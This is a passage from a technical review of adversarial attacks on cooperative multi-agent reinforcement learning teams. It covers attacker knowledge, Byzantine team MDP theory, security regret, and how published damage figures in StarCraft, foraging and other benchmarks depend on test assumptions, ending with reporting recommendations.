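The budgets are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 for foraging, and 0.05, 0.09 and 0.15 for the warehouse.

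These figures show only what the attacker gains by choosing the agent well instead of at random, not the damage from compromising one agent. The −19.24 in the first row would be the same whether compromising a randomly chosen agent had reduced the team's return by 2% or 40%.

With one altered agent, the gain from choosing the target averages 3.6 points over the 15 figures. With two altered agents in the same five tasks, it averages 14.9 points, but much of that comes from the foraging task in which all the agents must help. Without this task, the averages are 3.8 points for one agent and 7.1 for two. With one agent, choosing the target usually helps a little and occasionally a lot. In the foraging task, which depends most on cooperation, it hardly helps until the attacker can alter a second agent.

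Choosing which agent to attack also takes more access than altering that agent's observations. The network predicts each agent's observation from those of the other agents, so the attacker has to read the whole team's observations even if it alters only one. An attacker that has broken into a single robot has only that robot's observations, so it can neither train the network nor use it to choose a target. It could still copy the robot's weights, or record the robot's observations and actions to train a surrogate. If the team shares weights, either would also help it attack the other robots.

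## What the attacker sees while the attack is running

An attacker can have much more information during training than during the attack. In Adversarial Minority Influence, for example, Li and colleagues train the attacker using the global state and a reward, but the deployed attacker acts only on its own observation history. Attacks also differ in what they read while running. AdapAM reads the global state at every step to decide which agent to attack, whereas the Hadamard attack reads nothing.

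An attacker that sees the full state still doesn't know what a teammate will do next if the teammate chooses at random, so knowing the team's plan is a separate advantage. A small game shows how much knowing the plan helps.

### A matching game

Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the executed actions match and 0 otherwise. The attacker controls agent 2.

If the attacker sees agent 1's choice before acting, it picks the other number and the team earns 0, whatever policy agent 1 follows. If the attacker knows agent 1's policy but not its current choice, the result depends on the policy. Suppose agent 1 chooses 0 with probability $p$. The attacker does best by playing the number that agent 1 is less likely to choose, so the expected return is

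$$\min(p,\, 1-p).$$

If agent 1 is predictable, with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, the team earns 0. Tossing a fair coin guarantees the team 1/2 on average, and no policy can guarantee more. Sun and Wang use a version of this game in which the team earns 1 when the actions differ to show that a team may have to randomise.

Whether randomising lowers the team's expected return when nobody is attacking depends on how the agents coordinate, as the table of expected returns shows.

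| The attacker's information | Both agents always play 0 | Both follow one shared coin toss | Each tosses its own coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Nothing, so it guesses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The team's policy | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The policy and agent 2's own instruction | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent 1's choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a shared coin toss, the team still earns 1 when healthy and averages 1/2 against an attacker that knows only the policy. This protection disappears if the attacker can read agent 2's instruction, because agent 1 received the same one. The agents can hide their plan from such an attacker only by coordinating less. If each number is equally likely and the plan makes the agents match with probability $c \ge 1/2$, the team averages $c$ without an attack and $1-c$ against an attacker that reads the instruction.

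The table also shows how much practising beforehand helps an attacker that sees nothing at deployment. Practice lowers the return from 1/2 to 0 against a team that always plays 0, but doesn't help against a team that tosses coins.

QMIX agents take their top-scoring actions, so an attacker that has the weights and sees the teammates' observations can work out their next actions without intercepting anything. Without those observations, the actions may be as hard to predict as random ones, even though the policy is deterministic. For example, if an agent plays 0 whenever a private sensor reads "red", an attacker that can't see the sensor has to guess when the agent will play 0.

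### Insiders and blind attackers

Sun and Wang build a general theory around this difference. In their model, which they call a Byzantine team MDP, each step goes as follows:

1. A central policy chooses a planned joint action $a$, based on the public state and possibly on the public history.
2. The hostile members replace their own parts of the plan with actions $u$ of their choice. An insider has seen $a$ by then and a blind attacker hasn't.
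3. The executed action, written $a \oplus u$, determines the reward and the next state.
4. The team sees the reward and the next state. It doesn't see $u$ or the executed action, and it doesn't know which members are hostile.

Both kinds of attacker know the public history, and the blind attacker may also know the team's policy. The blind attacker doesn't see any instructions, even those to its own members, which puts it in the third row of the table above. A compromised robot that receives only its own instruction falls between the two models.

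Choosing a policy for such a team is a robust decision problem. In an ordinary decision problem, the decision-maker knows the probability that each action leads to each outcome. In a robust one, it knows only a set of possible probabilities and prepares for the worst of them, as if an adversary were choosing. Such problems are much easier to solve when the set is "rectangular", meaning that the adversary's choice in one place does not restrict its choice in another. The term comes from geometry, since any horizontal position in an upright rectangle can be paired with any vertical one.

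In an $(s,a)$-rectangular problem, the adversary chooses separately for every combination of state $s$ and action $a$. In an $s$-rectangular problem, it makes one choice per state that applies to all actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the first as a game in which the adversary moves after seeing the action, and the second as a game in which both sides move at once.

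*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. An $(s,a)$-rectangular adversary can make demand low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little. An $s$-rectangular adversary can let demand depend on the stock already in the shop, but not on the new order. The second adversary is more realistic if customers don't know what the shop has ordered.

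In the team, the adversary chooses the overwrites. An insider can prepare a different overwrite for each plan, so its problem is $(s,a)$-rectangular. A blind attacker must use the same overwrite, or the same probability distribution over overwrites, for every plan, which makes its problem $s$-rectangular.

Let $G_h(s,a,u)$ be the expected reward at step $h$ plus the value of all later steps, if the team plans $a$ in state $s$ and the attacker overwrites it with $u$. The most that the team can guarantee from step $h$ onwards is then

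$$V_h(s) = \max_{a}\, \min_{u}\; G_h(s,a,u) \qquad \text{against an insider,}$$

$$V_h(s) = \max_{p}\, \min_{u}\, \sum_a p(a)\, G_h(s,a,u) \qquad \text{against a blind attacker,}$$

where $p$ is a probability distribution over plans. Each line is worked out backwards from the last step, with $G_h$ using the later values from the same line. Against an insider, the minimum applies to each plan separately. Against a blind attacker, it applies to the average over plans, and an average can hide the plan the team is about to carry out. In the matching game, the first formula gives 0 and the second 1/2.

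The team therefore gains nothing by randomising against an insider. Sun and Wang prove that the team has an optimal policy that picks one fixed plan for each state and step. This agrees with the general theory of robust decisions, in which $(s,a)$-rectangular problems always have deterministic optimal policies, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes. Against a blind attacker, the best policy may have to be random. Grand-Clément points out that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which can be hard to explain to the people who must use the policy.

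In both models, remembering earlier events can help the attacker only if the team's behaviour depends on them. If the team's policy depends only on the current step and state, the insider has a worst-case response that depends only on the step, the state and the plan, and the blind attacker has one that depends only on the step and the state.

The sets in Sun and Wang's model contain exactly the outcomes that the hostile members can produce by overwriting their actions, so the team doesn't prepare for impossible attacks. Most robust models used in learning are less precise in this respect. They allow every set of probabilities within some distance of an estimate, some of which may be impossible for a real adversary to bring about.

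The precise results above assume that the attacker has no overall budget. If it could overwrite actions at only five steps of an episode, using one at the first step would leave four for the rest, so its choices at different points would restrict one another. The theory therefore doesn't cover attackers that can strike only occasionally.

### What a team cannot learn from its own results

The formulas assume that the team knows the game and which members are hostile. Sun and Wang mainly ask what a team without this knowledge can learn by playing $K$ episodes against an insider.

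They judge each policy by its security value, $W(\pi)$, which is the return it would earn against the worst possible overwrites. Let $v^*$ be the highest security value that any policy has, and let $m_k$ be the expected return in episode $k$ against the overwrites that the attacker actually uses. The security regret is the total shortfall in security over all the episodes, and it splits into two parts:

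$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(v^* - W(\pi_k)\big) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (v^* - m_k)}_{\text{return regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{response gap, } D_K}.$$

The return regret measures how the team did against the attack it faced, and the response gap measures how much worse that attack could have been. Suppose the best policy guarantees a return of 8, and the team uses one that guarantees only 5 but earns 9 because the attacker is holding back. The return regret for that episode is 8 − 9 = −1, the response gap is 9 − 5 = 4 and the security regret is 8 − 5 = 3. The team earned more than the best policy guarantees, even though its own policy is much less secure.

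The team can't detect this from its results. Sun and Wang prove it with two versions of a one-step game in which agent 2 is the attacker, and the team may know that it is. A hidden number $\theta$ is 0 in one version and 1 in the other. Agent 1 chooses $x$ and the attacker chooses $u$, each 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if $u = 0$ or $x = \theta$, and 0 otherwise.

The attacker plays $u = 0$ in every episode, so the team always earns 1, whatever agent 1 does and whatever $\theta$ is. The two versions produce identical records, so no learning method can tell them apart, however long it runs. But the attacker could switch to $u = 1$ at any time, and from then on only $x = \theta$ would earn anything.

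Suppose agent 1 plays 0 with probability $p$. Its security value is $p$ if $\theta = 0$ and $1-p$ if $\theta = 1$. The best possible value is 1 in both versions, so the shortfalls are $1-p$ and $p$, which add up to 1 in every episode. Over $K$ episodes they add up to $K$, so the expected security regret is at least $K/2$ in one of the versions. After 1,000 perfect episodes, the team would have zero return regret but an expected security regret of at least 500 in one of the versions.

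The team's task is easier if the attacker always does as much damage as it can, because the response gap is then zero and the team's results show how secure it is. The proof also assumes that the team learns only from plans, rewards and public states. Someone with an accurate simulator could set agent 2's action to 1, try both values of $x$ and find $\theta$ immediately. The result is therefore a reason not to treat a good operating record as evidence of security, but it doesn't rule out tests in which the operator controls the hostile member.

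### How fast a team could learn

Sun and Wang also describe a learning method with a guarantee. In each episode, the method predicts the rewards and states each policy would lead to, and keeps a set of candidate models that fit the data so far. It then draws a policy at random from a distribution designed to limit the loss under any candidate model that its predictions can't rule out.

For episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ possible joint actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the expected security regret is at most

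$$\tilde{O}\big(H^2 S \sqrt{AK}\big) + \mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes roughly halve the average cost per episode. The dependence on $S$ is better by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ than Sun and Wang obtain by directly adapting an earlier method by Appel and Kosoy. They achieve this by checking the predictions once per step of the episode instead of once for every state at that step. The second term is the response gap, and the pair of games shows that no method can remove it.

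The guarantee is far from practical. $A$ counts joint actions, so five agents with ten actions each give $A = 100{,}000$. The constants are also large. For two agents with two actions each, ten states and ten steps, the paper's explicit formula for the first term falls below the maximum possible regret of 10 per episode only after about 80 billion episodes. The method may do much better than its worst-case bound, but the paper offers only theory.

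The method also relies on a subroutine that finds a nearly optimal distribution over policies in each episode. Sun and Wang assume this subroutine exists and give no polynomial-time way to build it. They also leave open the lowest regret any method could achieve.

The model also assumes that the hostile members stay the same throughout, which excludes an attacker that moves from one robot to another. It requires a finite number of states, whereas the joints of a robot hand move continuously. The central planner works from a public state that even the blind attacker sees, so a hijacked robot that sees only its immediate surroundings has less information than either kind of attacker in the theory.

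### Attackers with a limited view

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) measures what attackers can do when they see only part of the game. The attackers are the team's opponents, not members of it. In the main test, the attacker controls one to four prey trying to escape a team of two or three slower predators. The predators' policies are frozen, and each predator sees the global state. The attacker cannot access their weights, but it can train its prey by playing against them. Unlike the attacker in Adversarial Minority Influence, it has a limited view during both training and the attack.

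Ma and colleagues limited the view in three ways:

- Uncertainty: each predator may be hidden from the prey at random, as when a sensor fails or an obstacle is in the way.
- Distance: the prey see only what is within a certain range.
- Region: a forest hides the agents inside it. This test used a second, similar game.

A single policy can be hard to train when the number of visible opponents keeps changing. SUB-PLAY therefore trains a separate policy for each number of predators in view. An attacker facing three predators has four policies, for zero to three in view, and switches between them. Because some of these situations are rare, SUB-PLAY shares experience between situations with similar numbers of visible predators, so that every policy has enough to learn from. In one setting, the prey saw all three predators 65% of the time and none only 4% of the time.

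On average, the attack reduced the predators' performance to 52% of its normal level under the uncertainty limit, 56% under the distance limit and 59% under the region limit. Performance combines how often the predators catch the prey and how often they collide with them. The normal level is their performance against prey that move at a fixed speed in a fixed direction and change course at random after a collision. Part of the drop therefore occurs simply because trained prey flee better than prey that don't try to escape.

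Comparing the results as the prey see less gives a better measure of how much sight matters. The table shows the share of episodes in which the predators caught the prey, for two learning algorithms, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. The figures come from the simplest of Ma and colleagues' three methods for estimating how often each situation occurs.

| Chance that a predator is hidden | DDPG | MADDPG |
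|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |
| 25% | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| 50% | 47.7% | 58.3% |
| 75% | 50.2% | 59.1% |
| 100% | 54.3% | 63.8% |

Prey that never saw a predator did almost as well as prey that saw all of them. This may be because escaping takes little information. In the replays, the trained prey run to the edge of the map at full speed and mostly stay there, and they are faster than the predators. Being blind would probably hurt the prey more in a game where they had to dodge at close range.

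Hiding a quarter of the predators from the attacker even helped it. Ma and colleagues think the simpler input made learning easier. A perfectly trained attacker could never gain by seeing less, since it could ignore what it didn't need. The gain therefore suggests that the attackers with a full view had not learned the best attack available to them, so the figures may understate how much seeing more can help an attacker.

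Ma and colleagues also tested defences. Retraining the predators against the attack was not enough to stop it, and combining several policies or fine-tuning the existing one helped only moderately. They suggest updating policies regularly and making the combined policies more diverse. Both would make the team harder to predict for an attacker that had prepared against one fixed policy, as tossing a coin does in the matching game.

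The percentages don't apply to a compromised team member, because the predators expect the prey to work against them, whereas teammates have learned to rely on one another. The information a compromised member needs also depends on the kind of harm it does. It needs to see very little to run away and leave its share of the work undone. To mislead its teammates, it usually has to know something about their situation. In the crate game, for example, a hostile agent 1 has to know where the crate is.

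## How reported damage depends on the assumptions

Cooperative teams under published attacks win between zero and a third of their battles, and much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the test. The table lists the main attacks with published scores.

| Attack | Channel | Knowledge | Agents reached | Budget | Task | Measure | Clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Observation | Weights, practice in the game | 1 of 5, fixed | 8.3 in total, on average | StarCraft 2s3z, QMIX | Win rate | 98.9% → 0% |
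| Guo and colleagues, flipped rewards | Reward, in training | Every reward in an episode | All 5 | Largest 10% of rewards | StarCraft 2s3z, MAPPO | Win rate | 100% → 0% |
| Fang and colleagues, backdoor | Action, after tampered training | Copies of the policies, a simulator that rewinds | 1 of 8 | 20 steps | StarCraft 8m, QMIX | Win rate | 96.8% → 4.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, AdapAM | Observation | Observations, actions, state, reward | 1 of 8, chosen at each step | Largest change 0.12 | StarCraft 8m, QMIX | Win rate | 100% → 0% |
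| Random changes, run by Chen and colleagues | Observation | Input ranges | All 8 | Largest change 0.33 | StarCraft 8m, QMIX | Win rate | 100% → 6% |
| Adversarial Minority Influence, run by Chen and colleagues | Action | Practice against the team | 1 of 8, fixed | None | StarCraft 8m, QMIX | Win rate | 100% → 25% |
| Lin and colleagues' attack, run by Chen and colleagues | Observation | Weights, practice in the game | 1 of 8, fixed | Largest change 0.15 | StarCraft 8m, QMIX | Win rate | 100% → 32% |
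| Standen and colleagues, strongest message attack | Message | Receivers' weights | 1 receiver per step | Distance of 1 | Traffic, four junctions | Return | −28.2 → −261.1 |
| Zhu, Jiang and Kong, MinMax-C | Observation | Weights, state, critics | 3 of 6, random | 0.06 per input | Robot hands, MAPPO-Lag | Safety cost | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Andam and colleagues, Misalign | Observation | Recorded observations | All 3 | 0.75 per input | Foraging, MAPPO | Episode length | 285% longer |

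The four attacks that Chen and colleagues ran on 8m are comparable because they all faced the same team and acted at every step. Lin and colleagues' attack and Adversarial Minority Influence match most closely, since both work through one fixed agent and differ mainly in the channel they use. Fang and colleagues used the same map and learning algorithm but trained their own team, so the damage they report is only roughly comparable.

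Both attacks on 2s3z reduced the win rate to zero, so they can't be ranked by win rate. The last three rows can't be compared with any other row. Converting them to percentages wouldn't help, since the traffic return fell by 826% and the safety cost rose from zero. The table omits environment attacks because those described earlier either targeted agents with separate rewards or were reported without measurements.

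Lin and colleagues' attack appears in two rows, with 0% of battles won in one and 32% in the other. The map, team size and implementation all changed between the two tests, so we can't tell which change caused the difference.

### One study with 13 disturbances

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 study by testing the same trained teams against every disturbance. They used three learning algorithms: MAPPO; HAPPO, a related algorithm for agents with different roles; and MADDPG, which trains each agent to output one definite action and adds random noise to it during training. The study included 18 tasks: six with robot hands, six with quadrotor swarms, three with traffic and three with power-grid voltage.

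For each task, the researchers trained teams with default settings and then changed one setting at a time, which gave 34 variants, each with five random seeds. They evaluated every trained team 27 times: once undisturbed, 13 times under a disturbance, and 13 times starting from the state a disturbance had left it in. This gives $5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620$ experiments. Each "experiment" is therefore one evaluation, and by this formula there were 3,060 trained teams.

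Six of the 13 disturbances alter observations and six alter actions. Each set of six consists of random noise, a "greedy" attack that chooses whatever looks most harmful at the current step, and a learned attack trained to do long-term harm, each applied to all agents or to a single agent. The 13th changes the environment, for example by making obstacles larger or electricity demand higher.

#### How strongly was the single agent disturbed?

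The main text gives a budget of 0.1 for disturbances to all agents and 0.2 for disturbances to one. For actions, the budget is the probability that the disturbing policy replaces the agent's own. In the appendix, however, the random and greedy policies take over a single agent's actions with "a large probability", and the learned policy does so with a probability of 1. In a robot-hand task of about 80 steps, a probability of 0.2 means about 16 hostile actions, while a probability of 1 means that every action is hostile. It is unclear from the paper which value the researchers used. The observation budget is also uncertain, because a sample command in the appendix sets it to 0.1 rather than 0.2 for what appears to be a single-agent test.

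The comparison between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them depends on whether the single-agent disturbance has probability 0.2 or 1, which means it replaces an average of 0.2 or 1 actions per step. In the largest power grid, which has 38 agents, disturbing every agent with probability 0.1 replaces an average of 3.8 actions per step, more than the single-agent disturbance at either probability. In the smallest grid, which has six agents, the team-wide average is 0.6, so the single-agent disturbance replaces fewer actions if its probability is 0.2 and more if it is 1.

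The researchers measured the environment disturbance in yet another way, by drawing 50 combinations of settings and keeping the worst result. Some of these settings, such as the collision penalty, are part of the reward, so changing them could alter a frozen team's score without changing its behavior.

### What the comparison found

This study measures robustness by a team's return under a disturbance, not by the share of its normal return that it keeps. If one team earns 100 normally and 60 when disturbed, and another earns 50 and 45, the first counts as more robust, although it lost 40% of its return and the second lost only 10%.

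This definition partly explains the study's finding that teams with a better clean return are also more robust under mild disturbances. With no disturbance, clean return and robustness would be identical. As expected, Li and colleagues found that the relationship weakens steadily as the disturbance becomes more severe ($r = 0.85$, $p < 0.001$). The practical lesson is still that a high clean return is little protection against a strong attack.

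#### From one channel to another

The researchers then asked whether teams that did well under one disturbance also did well under others. Performance was significantly less correlated across disturbances on different channels than across those on the same channel, with $F(2,153) = 9.53$ for robustness and $F(2,153) = 14.51$ for recovery (both $p < 0.001$). $F$ compares the differences between groups of correlations with the spread inside each group. The paper calls the channels "uncorrelated", but the test does not show that the correlations between them are zero.

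Correlations between single-agent and all-agent disturbances also differed from those within each scope, with $F(1,142) = 4.36$ for robustness ($p < 0.05$) and $F(1,142) = 7.00$ for recovery ($p < 0.05$). However, the analysis appears to count each pair of disturbances twice, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Thirteen disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs, but the degrees of freedom imply 156 values in the test of channels and 144 in the test of scopes. Halving the number of values would reduce the $F$ values for channels to about 4.7 and 7.1, which are still significant, and the $F$ values for scopes to about 2.1 and 3.5, which are below the usual threshold of about 4.

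The finding on scopes has separate support. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that an earlier method, M3DDPG, trained agents to expect small worst-case changes in everyone's actions, but its developers tested it with one agent that always behaved badly. According to the 2025 study, this mismatch between training and testing caused the method's failures.

The study's example for channels is less convincing. The study cites the 2023 Bayesian defence as robust to hostile actions but vulnerable to altered observations. The 2023 paper, however, reports that the defence beat its competitors under altered observations too. Both could be true, since a defence can beat its competitors and still lose much of its performance.

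The correlations describe teams not trained to resist disturbances. They show that a change in network size or learning rate that helps against disturbances on one channel may not help on another. They don't show how well a defence trained on one channel would work on another. They are consistent with the argument that full control of an agent's actions is at least as harmful as control of its observations, because that argument doesn't apply when both budgets are limited.

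#### Why the algorithms differ

No algorithm was significantly more robust overall. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, especially those of a single agent, and MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. The paper gives no test statistic for these differences, but it does show that MADDPG behaves unusually under action disturbances. The link between severity and the weakening correlation was weak for all three algorithms together ($r = 0.37$, $p = 0.19$) but became significant without the MADDPG outliers ($r = 0.69$, $p < 0.05$).

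Li and colleagues suggest that MAPPO and HAPPO cope better with bad observations because they train with a centralised critic. However, MADDPG's critics are centralised in much the same sense, since each takes every agent's actions as input (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026, *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). A centralised critic therefore can't explain the difference by itself.

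Their explanation for the action results is more plausible. MADDPG keeps adding noise to actions throughout training, so its agents learn to cope with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO become more predictable as they learn. If this is right, MADDPG teams trained with more noise should withstand action disturbances better. The researchers trained teams with five noise levels, from 0.001 to 1, but report only that the overall effect of more exploration depended on the task. Comparing those teams under action disturbances alone would test the explanation.

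In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one training setting affected robustness more than switching algorithms did. In the most sensitive task, changing one setting altered robustness by as much as 1,123% on the study's scale. Robustness also kept changing after the clean return had levelled off. Two papers may therefore both report attacks on a "MAPPO team" with a near-perfect clean score, even though the teams differ greatly in robustness.

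### Which agent is compromised, and who chooses it

In the crate game, a hostile agent harms the team only if it is agent 1. The correct figure for the damage from "one compromised agent" therefore depends on how that agent is chosen. The damage is 1 if the attacker chooses the agent, 1/3 on average if the agent is picked uniformly at random, and either 0 or 1 if the researcher fixes the agent in advance.

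Published studies use all three methods. Lin and colleagues fixed the agent, reasoning that an attacker might gain access to one node of a distributed system but not the rest. Zhu, Jiang and Kong chose agents at random, and AdapAM chooses a new one at every step. In tests by Chen and colleagues on 8m, the team won no games under AdapAM and 32% under Lin and colleagues' attack, even though AdapAM had no access to the weights and made slightly smaller changes. The freedom to switch agents probably explains much of this gap, but the attacks also choose their target actions differently.

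Andam and colleagues measured how much it matters which agents are compromised by comparing agents picked by a network with agents picked at random. Averaged over all the tasks they tested this way, picking by network lowered the return by 11.5 percentage points more than random picking in foraging, 6.2 more in the warehouse and 6.3 more in StarCraft. The largest difference, 57.7 points, came with two compromised agents in a foraging task that needs all three agents.

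It is better to attack each agent in turn and report every result, as Li and colleagues did when testing their Bayesian defence. The worst result then applies to an attacker who can choose which agent to compromise, and the average applies to one who takes whichever agent is easiest to break into.

### How much the team can spare

A team that can do its job with fewer members should suffer less when one is compromised. Chen and colleagues' results with one directly controlled agent fit this. The attack reduced the return by 34% and 39% for teams of eight and nine StarCraft units, and by 22% and 19% for teams of 24 and 27. The maps also differ in their units and difficulty, so team size may not be the only cause.

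The foraging tasks of Andam and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because the same grid also has a version where all the agents must lift each item together. The table shows how much longer episodes became under the Misalign attack when it altered every agent's observations by up to 0.2.

| Foraging task | Ordinary version | Every agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid, all visible | 52% | 104% |
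| 10×10 grid, all visible | 12% | 23% |
| 8×8 grid, sight of two squares | 32% | 139% |
| 10×10 grid, sight of two squares | 14% | 66% |

The delay at least roughly doubled in all four pairs when every agent had to help. Because the attack reached the whole team, these figures show how the need for agreement increases damage, not how well spare agents make up for a compromised one.

Having more agents than a task requires protects a team only if the remaining agents have learned to manage without the lost one. Guo and colleagues point out that ten trained soldiers beat eleven scripted ones almost every time on a standard StarCraft map. Yet when they made one member of an eleven-soldier team hostile, the ten honest soldiers won 6.3% of their battles with QMIX and none with MAPPO. Ten soldiers were enough in principle, so the loss of one soldier's firepower can't explain the defeats by itself.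 Either the hostile soldier did further harm, or the others had never learned to fight as ten. Repeating the test with an idle soldier in place of the hostile one would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Wins, return or time

Win rates exaggerate differences when battles are close and hide them when a team always wins or always loses. When Chen and colleagues ran Lin and colleagues' attack on 8m, it cut the return by 27% but the number of wins by 68%, and a report of the damage could accurately give either figure.

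Small samples also make the reported damage less certain. Guo and colleagues concluded from their eleven-soldier battles that QMIX withstands a hostile member better than MAPPO does. But QMIX won two of its 32 battles and MAPPO won none of its 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even winning none of 32 battles is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 9%.

Time to finish can reveal harm that the return doesn't, but the episode time limit caps how much delay it can measure. In several foraging tasks, the delay was exactly the same at attack budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, which suggests that episodes were already reaching the limit at 0.5.

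Reported damage also depends on how researchers average episodes. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of episodes, because outliers affect it less. But an attack may do most of its damage in those outliers. If an attack ruins one episode in five and doesn't affect the others, the ordinary mean falls by 20%, while the interquartile mean may not change.

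Some scores also measure a team's performance during the attack, while others measure it afterward. The 2025 study measures recovery as the return a team earns after a disturbance ends, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. In one task, slightly altered observations made two quadrotors drift away from their targets, but they reached the targets easily once the interference stopped. In another, two quadrotors restarted close to their target, accelerated too hard and overshot it, apparently because they had rarely been in that position during training. An attacker who can act only briefly needs to leave the team in a state like this, where it performs poorly even without further interference.

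### How hard the attacker tried

A reported loss is the most damage that one method achieved, so a small loss may just mean that the attack was poor. When Lin and colleagues used the one-step fast gradient sign method, the team won 28.7% of its battles. When they repeated the method in small steps, aimed at the action the Stalker scored lowest, the team won 7.3%. Both figures are above the 3.4% win rate under random actions, so a researcher who had tried only these two attacks might have concluded that false observations do less harm than a malfunction.

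*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack called AAT and tests it in the same setting, on one Stalker of a QMIX team on 2s3z. AAT lowered the reward and the win rate more than five other attacks did. It also lowered the reward more than FGSMLW, a version of Lin and colleagues' attack. Judging by its name, FGSMLW is the version based on the fast gradient sign method, which is not their strongest. Their strongest attack already leaves the team with no wins, so only the reward could show any further improvement.

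Attacks that need training raise the same concern, as the gap on 8m between Adversarial Minority Influence and the 20-step backdoor suggests. Their damage figures would be more trustworthy if papers showed that the damage had stopped growing with further training, though this wouldn't prove that no better attack exists.

### Whether teammates can respond

Frozen teammates can react to what a compromised agent did earlier in the episode only if their networks have memory. The QMIX agents that Lin and colleagues attacked had memory. The default networks in the 2025 study had none, so most of its teams could not recognise a hostile member from its past behaviour. The study also included variants with memory and found no consistent benefit, but none of these teams had met a hostile member in training, so they had no reason to learn to recognise one.

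Training with attackers doesn't guarantee a useful response either. Chen and colleagues repeated their tests on teams trained with ROMANCE, which exposes a team to varied attackers. The table shows the share of battles won when an attacker directly controls one of the team's soldiers or other units.

| Map | Ordinary team: clean | Ordinary team: attacked | ROMANCE team: clean | ROMANCE team: attacked |
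|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 17% | 91% | 19% |
| 8m | 100% | 25% | 94% | 22% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 36% | 90% | 33% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 39% | 84% | 37% |

The special training lowered the win rate without an attack on every map and raised the win rate under attack on only one map, by two points. The Bayesian defence did much better, but on a map where the honest members were not outnumbered. Testing both defences on the same map would show how much of the difference comes from the defence rather than the map.

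The ROMANCE teams look slightly more robust when damage is measured as the drop from the clean score. On 8m they lost 72 points and the ordinary teams lost 75, but the ordinary teams won more battles both with and without the attack. A defence can reduce this drop simply by making the team perform worse when it is not under attack.

### Failures that were already there

A team can fail without an attacker, and a damage figure may include such failures. Gross and colleagues developed a method called DisQ to find them. It applies to agents that learn to estimate the return they can expect from each action, as QMIX's predecessors and relatives do. Since the agents share a reward, their estimates for the same situation should roughly agree. DisQ takes each agent's highest estimate, $Q_i^{\max}$, and adds up the differences between all pairs:

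$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s) \right|.$$

If one agent estimates a return of 100 and the other estimates 20, $D$ is 80. The tester runs an episode from a starting state only if $D$ exceeds a threshold, set so that about one state in ten qualifies. Nobody alters the agents' observations or actions, so the team's own behavior causes every failure found this way.

The method combines DisQ with a genetic search, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the starting states that led to the lowest rewards. The table gives the average reward and the failure rate. An episode counts as a failure if its reward falls within roughly the lowest 5% of rewards from random starting states.

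| Task | Random starts | Genetic search | Genetic search with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | −48.1 (5.0%) | −60.5 (10.8%) | −75.5 (22.7%) |
| Covering landmarks, 2 agents, separate networks | −34.5 (5.0%) | −40.2 (15.0%) | −44.6 (20.3%) |
| Covering landmarks, 3 agents, shared network | −127.9 (5.0%) | −154.1 (20.7%) | −129.1 (5.9%) |
| Covering landmarks, 4 agents, shared network | −214.3 (5.0%) | −281.4 (27.2%) | −273.8 (26.4%) |
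| Knight, wizard and zombies, shared network | −446.7 (5.2%) | −447.1 (5.7%) | −446.4 (5.2%) |

In the first task, unfavourable starting states alone made the reward 57% worse. If researchers tested an attack from such states and compared the result with the team's ordinary score, they would credit the attacker with damage that it didn't cause.

DisQ misses some weaknesses. In the zombie game, between 63% and 85% of failures involved no large disagreement at any step, and the agents' starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward. With three agents covering landmarks, the search did better without DisQ. The method also needs access to the agents' estimates, which a team's developer has but an outside tester may not.

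Gross and colleagues distinguish a failure, which is any episode with a low enough reward, from a coordination failure, in which agents make incompatible choices even though each does what it estimates to be best. Reward alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Two agents trained separately to cover landmarks collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. If teammates get in each other's way in a replay, that is therefore weak evidence that an attacker misled them, unless they did so less often before the attack.

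Running each starting state twice, once with the attack and once without, separates the failures the attack causes from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose that out of 1,000 starting states, 50 lead to failure without the attack, 300 lead to failure with it, and 40 are in both groups. The attack then caused 260 failures and prevented 10. The 30% failure rate under attack includes 4 percentage points that would have occurred anyway. In a simulator, using the same random numbers in both runs also removes much of the random variation from the comparison.

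### What makes a damage figure usable

To apply a published figure to another team, or compare it with another attack, a reader needs the following information:

- What the attacker altered, at what share of steps and in how many agents, with both the largest and the total change. For actions, the probability of replacement should be explicit for every test.
- What the attacker knew during preparation and what it could read during the attack.
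- Who chose the compromised agent, and the result for each agent that could have been chosen.
- The clean score of the same trained team, its training settings, and whether its members have memory or keep learning.
- The score with the agent idle, with the agent acting at random and, for altered inputs, with random noise of the same size.
- The score of a smaller team trained without that agent, which shows how much of the loss preparation could have avoided.
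- Raw returns alongside win rates or completion times, with the number of episodes, the spread between training runs and the share of very bad episodes.
- Results from the same starting states with and without the attack.
- Evidence that more training or more search steps no longer increased the damage.

The idle-agent score is among the cheapest of these to obtain, since it needs no attack and no new training.

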